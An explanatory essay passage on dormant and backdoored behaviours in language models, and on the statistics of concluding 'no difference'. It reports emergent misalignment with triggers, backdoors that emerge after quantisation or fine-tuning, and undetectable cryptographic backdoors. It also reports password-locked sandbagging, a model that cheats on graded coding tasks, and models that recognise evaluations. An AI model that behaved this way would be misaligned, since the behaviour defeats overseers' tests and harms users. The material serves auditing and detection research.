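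Many dormant effects change what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The original GPT-4o could presumably write harmful advice if a novelist wanted some for a villain. The recipes made the model give such advice to people who had not asked for it. Whether this counts as a new capacity depends on how we describe X in the working definition. The model could already "write harmful advice", but it probably could not "give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question".

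The trigger may be an input, such as a code word at the start of a prompt, or a kind of situation, such as any conversation about the sea. It may also be a later change to the model, such as more training. Testers can look for code words and situations by trying more prompts, but if the trigger is a later change, they have to make that change first. The light-sensitive grafts in the Stanford rats needed both a signal (the light) and a later change (the training).

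### Emergent misalignment with a trigger

The fish experiment follows a discovery that Jan Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that had security holes, without warning the user. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled a programming task.

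Other researchers then proposed remedies, such as mixing the bad data with harmless data or training the model on harmless data afterwards. To test several of these remedies, Dubiński and colleagues asked the models eight open-ended questions a hundred times each and had another language model judge the answers. They asked the questions both with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data.

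| Fine-tuning data | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | The same | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
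| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in helpful chat almost eliminated misaligned answers to questions without the cue, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. With the cue, the model trained on 20 per cent insecure code was nearly as misaligned as the one trained on 90 per cent. A developer who asked only questions without the cue would have had little reason to suspect either model.

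Training on helpful chats afterwards worked much better. Only one answer in about 250 was still misaligned under the cue, which suggests that this training removed most of the effect. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same cue, so Dubiński and colleagues are right to stress that some misalignment survived.

In the 2025 work, the control models were trained on code that users had requested for teaching, and they showed no broad misalignment. The new result shows that this finding depended on the prompts and the model. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero even with the classroom note, so the note alone does not explain the 7.1 per cent. But GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent with the note.

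Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user wanted. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data in which a few dozen answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without it, models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the test prompt used the same unusual formatting as those answers. When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time.

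When the researchers gave the models that instruction during the test, the rate was close to 100 per cent. The persona also came back at substantial rates after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but brought the persona back in up to 90 per cent of answers from others, although the models differed only in random choices during training. So even someone who has read all the training data cannot be sure which prompts will trigger the persona. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona returned only after prompts very similar to that instruction.

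Models can learn these conditions without a contrast between good and bad examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice alone. Every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. Between 0 and 1 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned without that instruction, compared with between 12 and 23 per cent with it. The separation was weaker for bad financial advice, where 6 to 16 per cent of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

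Saxena also argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its exact wording, because rephrased instructions still worked. In one model, rephrasing cut the rate from 21.8 per cent to 10 or 11 per cent, but the rephrased instructions named the same two tags. The Hitler models reacted to an instruction that shared words with the original but had the opposite meaning, which suggests that wording matters a good deal too.

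### Changes that release an effect

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed image classifiers had nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved quite differently on a small subset of pictures, although nobody had planted a hidden behaviour in them.

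Someone can also plant an effect that appears only after a model is compressed. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports experiments with image classifiers in which a planted effect was negligible with 32-bit weights but rose sharply after quantisation to 8 bits. In a control model, an ordinary planted effect appeared almost every time at every precision. Tests on the 32-bit model would therefore be a poor guide to the behaviour of the compressed copy that people run.

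Further training can also bring out a hidden change. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small language models to pass safety tests but change their behaviour after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data of the user's choosing. In one experiment, the planted change was a loss of safeguards. The table gives the share of harmful requests that a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 complied with before and after 2,000 steps of a user's training.

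| Model | Before | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Altered | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

Before the user's training, the altered model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. The ordinary model also became less safe after harmless training, so nearly half of the altered model's rise to 90 per cent after training on programming data would probably have happened without the tampering.

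In another experiment, the planted behaviour was to mention McDonald's in answers on other subjects. The altered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did this in 0.3 per cent of answers before the user's training and 65.3 per cent after training on mathematics. After training on general instructions, the rate was 0.6 per cent, presumably because that data taught the model to answer normally. A third planted behaviour, refusing innocent requests, appeared clearly only after training on some of the datasets, and its rate never exceeded about 25 per cent.

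Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect as robust to the user's choices, but their results are more mixed. In a small Llama model, training on medical questions with the standard settings produced the advertisement in 44 per cent of answers. Doubling the size of the training steps reduced that to 0.6 per cent. The tampering also did some visible damage, lowering Phi-2's score on a set of science questions from 76.3 to 66.5 per cent. The group tested no models with more than three billion weights. They advise users to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, since the planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps.

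### A planted effect that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test can find every dormant effect, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions are true. Their proof concerns backdoors, which are dormant effects that someone plants on purpose.

Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier, h, answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). A dishonest company delivers a different classifier, h*, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which

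h*(x′) = −h*(x).

It could then sell applicants a small change to their paperwork, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T accepts h*] − Pr[T accepts h]| is negligible.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A tester with unlimited time might still find the backdoor.

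The first theorem covers testers who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any such function. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The altered classifier contains a signature check and departs from its normal answer only when the input includes a valid signature. Random testing has almost no chance of producing one, and no efficient search does much better. The proof works for classifiers of any design.

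A tester who can inspect the whole classifier, including its weights, still cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the honestly trained one. But the tester might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise, and so have good reason to suspect a hidden effect without knowing what would trigger it.

A second theorem covers testers who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. One of these has the form

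h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and fixed, and training sets only the wᵢ. The dishonest company follows the correct training procedure on the correct data but chooses "random" numbers with a hidden pattern. If certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honest one, even one that analyses the weights.

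These results do not show that ordinary fine-tuning creates undetectable effects. Both proofs need someone who plants the effect deliberately and keeps a secret. Nobody kept a key to the fish model, and a tester who happened to mention fishing could find its effect. The second theorem also does not cover networks whose training adjusts every layer, as language models' training normally does. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. (They show that the signature version can.)

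How an effect enters a model can also affect how well its trigger can be hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for separating triggers from other inputs reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the training succeeds, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then run the same training and get a model that also recognises triggers, with an error rate no higher than the larger of the attacker's rates of missed and false triggers. The attacker's model therefore could not learn a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn.

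The results of experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's setting is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because the effects in both come from data. But the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of triggers. An auditor with a finished model usually has none, and the result offers no way to discover that a trigger exists.

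### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Auditors want methods that find many dormant effects, even if no method can find all of them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose one that resembles a relearning test. They expect a model that already shows a behaviour under some condition to learn more easily to show it generally.

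The auditor first chooses a behaviour to look for and collects a few hundred blatant examples of it, with no trigger in them. The next step is to fine-tune the suspect model on these examples while changing only a random fraction p of its trainable weights. A judge scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor then repeats the process with all the trainable weights free to change and calculates

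R = score with fraction p ÷ score with all of them.

Finally, the auditor does the same with control models, or with control behaviours that the auditor has no reason to expect in the suspect model. The choice of p matters because almost any model can learn a behaviour if all its weights can change, and no model learns much if too few of them can.

The group trained five test models, each of which misbehaved in one way when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. For example, one agreed with users' bad arguments and another left out obvious risks. Five controls saw the same prompts in training but learned to always answer properly. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the behaviours did not distinguish the test models from the controls. After fine-tuning 5 per cent of the weights, all five test models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

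The method scored five hits out of five, but one that works only 60 per cent of the time would also do this about one time in thirteen. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. That would require fixing a threshold in advance and applying it to many models, including many with no hidden behaviour.

Auditors also rarely have a control that differs from the suspect only in the behaviour they are looking for. The group tested the method without controls by comparing how readily each test model learned each of the five behaviours, and it identified four of them. It failed on "laziness" (stopping partway through a list of tasks). All five models had difficulty learning this, including the one that already did it under its trigger. The group suspects the list format was the cause, since the other behaviours involved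 ordinary prose.

The method also distinguished seven models built by other researchers from the model they were based on. The group started with thirteen models and kept only those that clearly showed their behaviour when triggered, so the result provides little evidence about weaker effects. The training examples in these tests were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly, which is closer to an auditor's situation.

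The most realistic test used a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code when it could not. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was zero for two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but has to guess which behaviour to look for. Nobody would have collected examples of Hitler's musical tastes, for instance, unless they already suspected something odd. Even after a positive result, the auditor doesn't know when the model will misbehave.

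### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) present a method that does not require guessing the hidden behaviour or its trigger. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, and record the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then fine-tune the clean model until its activity on those prompts closely matches the suspect's. Since the prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. Auditors usually lack a version of the suspect that was never trained to have the hidden behaviour, and the copy is a rough substitute.

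The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and measures how much they disagree. One version of the score for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activity in a given layer, and the sum runs over all the layers. The score is zero if the activity points in the same direction in every layer. A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect does something that the copy did not learn.

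Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts each. One model replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quotation, but their average score was about six standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts, so an auditor can get a clue without finding the trigger.

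The researchers scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first. For the eight models with planted backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The method scored 0.87 on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that did little better than guess on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password, so a benchmark run without the password would have underestimated the model's knowledge.

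The model with the perfect score had learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and the model's recent training had been almost entirely on such tasks. That training might have made the group stand out even if the model had not learned to cheat.

These scores are not a hit rate, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the detector. Even if a model has no hidden behaviour, some group of prompts will rank first, and about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5 per cent. Running the method on many clean models would show how often an auditor would wrongly find something suspicious in the rankings.

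The method did worst on political censorship in a DeepSeek model. Neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten, and politically sensitive questions about China scored only 0.85 standard deviations above ordinary prompts by the formula given earlier. The signal was clearer in a Qwen model, where the researchers could show that the difference came from the later stages of training but not that anyone had intended it.

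The method is also weak at finding triggers that have no meaning. Two of the suspect models would comply with any harmful request that ended in a particular string of characters. Ordinary prompts do not resemble such a string, so the method could not identify it. Requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives did rank near the top, which suggested tampering with the models' refusals. But any two separately trained models will differ somewhat in what they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering.

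None of the models tested in either detection paper had a cryptographically protected trigger. Both methods are efficient tests, so if the lattice assumption holds, no version of either could expose the hidden pattern in the simple networks that the second theorem covers. A language model with a signature check in its weights would be a fairer test of both methods. Activation matching might detect the check if it disturbed the model's activity on ordinary prompts, but the copy might equally learn to reproduce the disturbance.

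## How much a finding of no difference proves

Suppose a laboratory tests twenty rats with brain grafts, or an auditor gives a modified model 3,000 prompts, and neither finds a difference from unaltered rats or models. The sample may have been too small to distinguish a real difference from chance variation, or the tests may never have created the conditions in which the difference would appear. A larger sample of the same tests would solve only the first problem.

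### "Not significant" does not mean "the same"

Researchers usually compare two groups by calculating a p value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the alteration has no effect. By convention, they call the difference significant if p is below 0.05. A p value of 0.4 means the data would be unsurprising if the alteration had no effect, but the same data might be just as unsurprising if it had a large effect.

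Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. The trial therefore had only a 5 per cent chance of a significant result, even if one treatment was better by the amount they considered worthwhile. It found no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

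A test with a threshold of 0.05 also gives a significant result 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference. The trial was therefore about as likely to give a significant result if there was no difference as if there was a worthwhile one, so its null result was almost no evidence against a worthwhile difference.

It is a common mistake to conclude that there is no effect because a result was not significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them made this mistake.

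### Power and the smallest effect of interest

The power of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. For two groups of n animals, it is roughly

power = Φ(d√(n/2) − 1.96).

Here d is the true difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how much individual animals vary. Usually, about two-thirds of them score within one standard deviation of the average. Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z. With small groups, power is slightly lower than the formula gives, because researchers must also estimate the standard deviation from their data.

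An experiment with ten animals in each group has an 80 per cent chance, the usual target for statistical power, of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The Stanford group compared nine rats with eleven, so its power was almost the same. A loss of 1.3 standard deviations would put the average rat with a graft below about 90 per cent of rats without one. An experiment of this size would detect a loss of half a standard deviation only about 18 per cent of the time.

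Whether this matters depends on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change anyone's conclusion or decision. It has to be larger than zero because, according to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, nobody can show that an effect is exactly zero, since the averages in any finite sample will differ a little by chance. The chapter credits the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann with proposing in 1954 that researchers test whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest".

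### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a difference worth caring about, and the data have to rule it out. The researchers first choose a margin, Δ, equal to the smallest effect of interest. If the two groups have averages M₁ and M₂, they calculate

t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ) ÷ SE

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ) ÷ SE

SE = s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and SE, the standard error, measures how much the difference between the averages would vary by chance. The researchers can conclude that the groups are equivalent if t_L is high enough and t_U low enough. In large samples, this means above 1.65 and below −1.65. The test gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

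Lakens gives an example from psychology in which a small study had found that exposure to organic food made people harsher in their moral judgments. When the study was repeated with 184 people, the two groups' judgments averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the test statistics for the lower and upper bounds are t_L = 3.14 and t_U = −2.69, so the data rule out an effect larger than the margin in either direction.

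If the true difference is zero, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² ÷ Δ²

with Δ in standard deviations. For a 5 per cent error rate and 80 per cent power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. Showing equivalence within half a standard deviation then takes 69 animals a group, or 70 by Lakens's exact calculation. Equivalence within a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,713.

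The Stanford experiment and the Nanjing experiments on fear had nine to thirteen animals per group. With ten per group, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.78 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. So even if the two groups' measured averages were identical, the experimenters could not conclude that the true difference was smaller than half a standard deviation.

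If no theory or practical need suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to test for. This at least makes them state what they have ruled out. But with ten rats per group, the margin would be about 1.4 standard deviations, so rats could lose a good deal of memory and still count as "equivalent". When the question is whether a graft has changed an animal, it makes more sense to choose the margin first and say so if the experiment is too small.

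Pooling results can reveal an effect that single studies miss. Altman and Bland mention 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit, but the pooled results of all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. Neuroscientists could also pool graft experiments, but only if the experiments used similar tissue, sites and tests.

### A coding score that fell by six problems

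The same statistics apply to models, with test questions in place of animals. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) added a step to existing unlearning methods. The step pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted text away from its activity on other text. To check whether this harms other abilities, they compared one model unlearned with the step to one unlearned without it on 13 measures. No difference exceeded 1.2 standard errors, and they concluded that capability was "preserved".

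They were careful not to claim an improvement, although eight of the measures had improved. But "preserved" is also a claim, and the evidence for it varies a great deal between benchmarks. The intervals below are calculated from the differences and standard errors they report.

| Benchmark | Change in score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.003 | −0.01 to +0.01 |
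| MBPP (programming) | −0.006 | −0.07 to +0.06 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.037 | −0.14 to +0.07 |

The MMLU result is good evidence that general knowledge, as MMLU measures it, was unaffected. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the score fell from 0.451 to 0.415. This drop is 0.67 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 0.14, nearly a third of the original score. The MBPP result makes such a large loss of programming ability less likely, but it does not rule out a loss of 0.07.

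The scores correspond to 74 and 68 solved problems. The reported standard error results from treating the two models as if they had attempted separate sets of problems, but both attempted the same 164. A paired comparison would use only the problems on which the models differ. If the second model failed six problems that the first had solved, and solved none that the first had failed, the fall would be statistically significant, because six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. If it failed thirty that the first had solved, and solved twenty-four that the first had failed, the fall would be far from significant, even though the outcome would have changed on a third of the problems.

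### Answers that change while the score does not

Hooker and colleagues' compressed image classifiers kept nearly the same accuracy but behaved differently on some pictures. If L is the number of questions that a model used to get right and now gets wrong, G is the number that went the other way, and N is the total, then

change in accuracy = (G − L) ÷ N

flip rate = (G + L) ÷ N.

If a model scores 80 per cent both before and after compression, anywhere from none to 40 per cent of its answers may have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate counts these changes but misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter if the model used to say "I don't know" and now confidently makes up an answer.

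Some flips are noise, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The same model may answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Researchers should run the unaltered model twice and count the flips between runs. Only flips beyond that number are evidence that the alteration had an effect.

A more demanding approach is to compare the probabilities of all the possible outputs. If the original model gives output x the probability P(x) for some prompt, and the altered model gives it Q(x), the total variation distance between them is

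TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two models' outputs on a prompt is 0 if the models behave identically on that prompt and 1 if they never give the same output. If one of the two models is chosen at random to produce a single output, someone who sees that output can guess which model produced it with a success rate of at most ½(1 + TV). If TV is 0.01, the limit is 50.5 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin.

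There are too many possible paragraphs to add up this sum for long answers, so researchers usually compare the distribution of some score instead. On the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, the score is the truth ratio, which measures how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to incorrect versions of it. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the data. It finds

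D = the largest value of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|,

where F_U(x) and F_R(x) are the proportions of questions on which the unlearned and retrained models score x or less. This can detect a difference even when the averages match. In one of Tang and Khanna's comparisons, their extra step raised the p value of this test from about eight in a trillion to 0.52.

TOFU calls the p value "forget quality" and treats a high one as a sign that the models are close. But a p value also depends on the number of questions. With 400 questions, the number Tang and Khanna describe, D has to exceed about 0.10 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the test would almost certainly have detected a true gap of 0.2. With 40 questions, D has to exceed about 0.30, so two quite different models could look alike. Reporting D with a confidence interval would avoid the problem.

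Even a perfect match in behaviour would hold only for the prompts researchers tried and for the model in its current state. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched an English-only model's full output distribution almost exactly, but it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

### From a null result to a probability

Ethics committees and regulators want to know how likely it is that something changed, which a p value does not tell them. Bayes' rule does, but it needs an estimate of how likely a change was before the test. Call that prior probability q. If the test has power w and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the probability of a change after a null result is

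P(change | null) = q(1 − w) ÷ [q(1 − w) + 0.95(1 − q)].

"Change" here means a change of the size the researchers used to calculate the power. If a change and no change were equally likely beforehand, a null result on a test with 30 per cent power leaves a 42 per cent probability that there was a change (0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.475)). The table shows how this probability depends on the prior probability and the power.

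| Probability of a change before the test | After a null result, 5% power | 30% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 32% |

An experiment with ten animals per group has about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 60 animals per group.

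People will disagree about the prior probability that a graft affects touch. Someone who expects a large graft in the touch cortex to do so might start at 90 per cent, and a sceptic at 10 per cent. A null result on a weak test should hardly change either estimate. A null result on a strong test brings the two estimates closer, though a gap remains.

Several null results are stronger evidence against a change than one if each test could have detected the same change. If a change was as likely as not beforehand, three independent tests with 30 per cent power that all find nothing reduce its probability to 29 per cent. The Stanford rats' three null results can't be combined in this simple way, because the tests measured different abilities in the same animals, and a rat can lose some memory without walking any less.

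### No bad answers in 3,000 prompts

Auditors of models often count bad answers and find none. If a model gives a bad answer to a proportion p of prompts, the probability of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who read about operations with no complications. For a model with no bad answers in 3,000 prompts, the upper limit on the rate of bad answers is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

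Smaller samples need the exact formula. The Stanford group recorded no seizures in three rats with grafts, which gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the proportion of such rats that have seizures.

An upper limit on a rate is different from a best estimate, which depends partly on the auditor's starting assumptions. Suppose an auditor begins by treating every rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. If 3,000 prompts then produce no instance of the behaviour, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate of 1 ÷ 3,002, or about 0.03 per cent. Another common starting point, also meant to be neutral, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever is already known about the event, partly because neutral starting points can conflict like this.

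The same paper cautions that upper limits can mislead when people use them in later calculations. For example, if one model gives no bad answers in 300 prompts and another gives none in 3,000, the upper limits on their rates of bad answers are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A company that treated these limits as estimates would think the first model ten times as dangerous as the second, when the only difference is that the first was tested on fewer prompts.

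The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. If an auditor writes ten questions and rewords each of them 300 times, and the rewording does not affect the model's responses, there are only ten independent observations and the upper limit is 26 per cent.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to prompts of the kind in the test. If a dormant effect has a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, the chance that 3,000 random prompts include it is

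1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

Someone who thought the model equally likely to have or lack such an effect should still put the chance that it has one at 49.9 per cent after the test. A test would need about three million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. A service that handles a hundred million prompts a day would receive it about a hundred times.

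### Split-brain patients

Coverage is the range of conditions that a set of tests includes, and it is separate from sample size. Neurologists held a false belief for about two decades because their tests had poor coverage.

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Around 1940, surgeons began cutting it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. Akelaitis and his co-workers studied these patients for about 15 years. *Interhemispheric Visual Communication in Human Commissurotomy Subjects* (Johnson, 1980) lists abilities that Akelaitis's group found undisturbed, including language, depth perception, learning to draw while looking in a mirror, and recognising colours, objects and letters on either side of the visual field.

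According to *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), Akelaitis examined more than two dozen patients whose corpus callosum had been cut and found no consistent problem that he could attribute to the cut. The view that cutting it caused no such problem became the general doctrine of the 1940s and 1950s. Some researchers suggested that the corpus callosum did nothing important except spread seizures, or that it only held the brain together. One woman could not read words on her left after surgeons cut the back half of her corpus callosum, but the many negative findings outweighed this and other contrary evidence. The absence of symptoms still puzzled some neurologists because the structure is so large and central. In effect, they had a high prior probability that cutting it would change something.

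In the 1950s, Ronald Myers and Roger Sperry cut the corpus callosum in cats, along with the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one half of the brain. When they trained a cat to tell two patterns apart with one eye covered, it could not do the task using only the eye that had been covered, though cats with an intact corpus callosum could.

*Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* (Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry, 1962) then reported early results from a 48-year-old war veteran whose surgeon had cut the corpus callosum and two smaller connections. These results tended to support the findings in animals.

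The tests that revealed the effect in people examined one half of the brain at a time. Whatever appears to the left of where someone is looking goes to the right half of the brain, and the left half usually controls speech. An experimenter can flash a word on the left too briefly for the eyes to move towards it. Sperry's Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (1981), describes patients who could then pick out the matching object by hand, although follow-up questions showed that the speaking half of the brain did not know what the word was.

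In ordinary life these patients seemed normal. Sperry says that most, given up to a year to recover, would go undetected "even through an entire routine medical exam". Johnson suggests several reasons why earlier researchers missed the symptoms. If patients can move their eyes and speak freely, both halves of the brain can see an object, or one can hear what the other has said. Familiar tasks may need only one half, or may rely on deeper parts that the surgeon did not cut. Also, only one of Akelaitis's patients had lost both the corpus callosum and the anterior commissure, a smaller connection.

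Some of Akelaitis's null results may have been right. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues gave tests of this one-sided kind to three people with a complete cut and one who had kept only the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum. The first three showed clear signs of disconnection, but the fourth showed none in vision, touch, language or spatial tasks. One patient is not enough to establish how often this happens, but the result is much better evidence of preserved function than Akelaitis's, because the same tests detected the loss in the other three.

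The disconnection is also only partial. Johnson tested four patients 10 to 15 years after surgery, and three could answer simple spoken questions about something on their left, such as whether a number was odd or even. Johnson suggests that pathways in the midbrain may carry some of this information and notes that the patients' abilities seemed to change over the years.

Akelaitis could have examined two thousand patients with the same methods he used and still missed the effect that Gazzaniga and colleagues began to see in a single patient. Sample-size formulas would not have exposed the problem, because they assume that the tested cases are a random sample of the cases that matter.

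The same applies to the model that gave harmful answers to 8.7 per cent of prompts about a fishing trip. Suppose that fishing comes up in one conversation in 10,000 and the model is harmless the rest of the time. An auditor who tried 3,000 random prompts would have less than a 3 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer, while one who tried a hundred prompts about fishing trips would be almost certain to see one. An auditor who didn't know to ask about fishing could divide 3,000 prompts equally among thirty subjects. If all the answers were harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers would be 3 per cent for each subject, compared with 0.1 per cent overall for random prompts, but the auditor would very likely find any problem that was common within a subject on the list.

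### Animals and models as test subjects

Many of the difficulties in testing animals do not arise with models. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before the change and give both versions the same questions. Ordinary testing does not change the weights, so every conversation can start from the same state and the order of the tests does not matter. A rat, however, learns from exploring a maze, and nobody can undo that learning before the next test. If a test changes the model, as relearning does, the tester can run it on a copy.

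To show that two models scoring around 50 per cent are equivalent within one percentage point, a tester would need about 43,000 questions, or fewer with a paired comparison. A model can easily answer that many, but somebody still has to write questions different enough to count separately.

These advantages apply to conclusions about one model. A claim about a method, such as "this kind of unlearning does not harm programming ability", needs several models trained with that method, just as a claim about grafts needs several animals. Each training run counts as one animal, however many questions the resulting model answers. For instance, one prompt used by Dubiński and colleagues brought out the Hitler persona in some models but not in others trained on the same data. Tang and Khanna repeated their main comparison with three training runs and found a similar improvement in forgetting each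 time, but their table of general abilities comes from a single evaluation run.

Recent models, unlike rats, may also recognise that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, adding more prompts of the same kind will not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Auditors can try prompts taken from real conversations, which should be harder to recognise as tests, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the prompts become more realistic.

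## What measurements inside the system add

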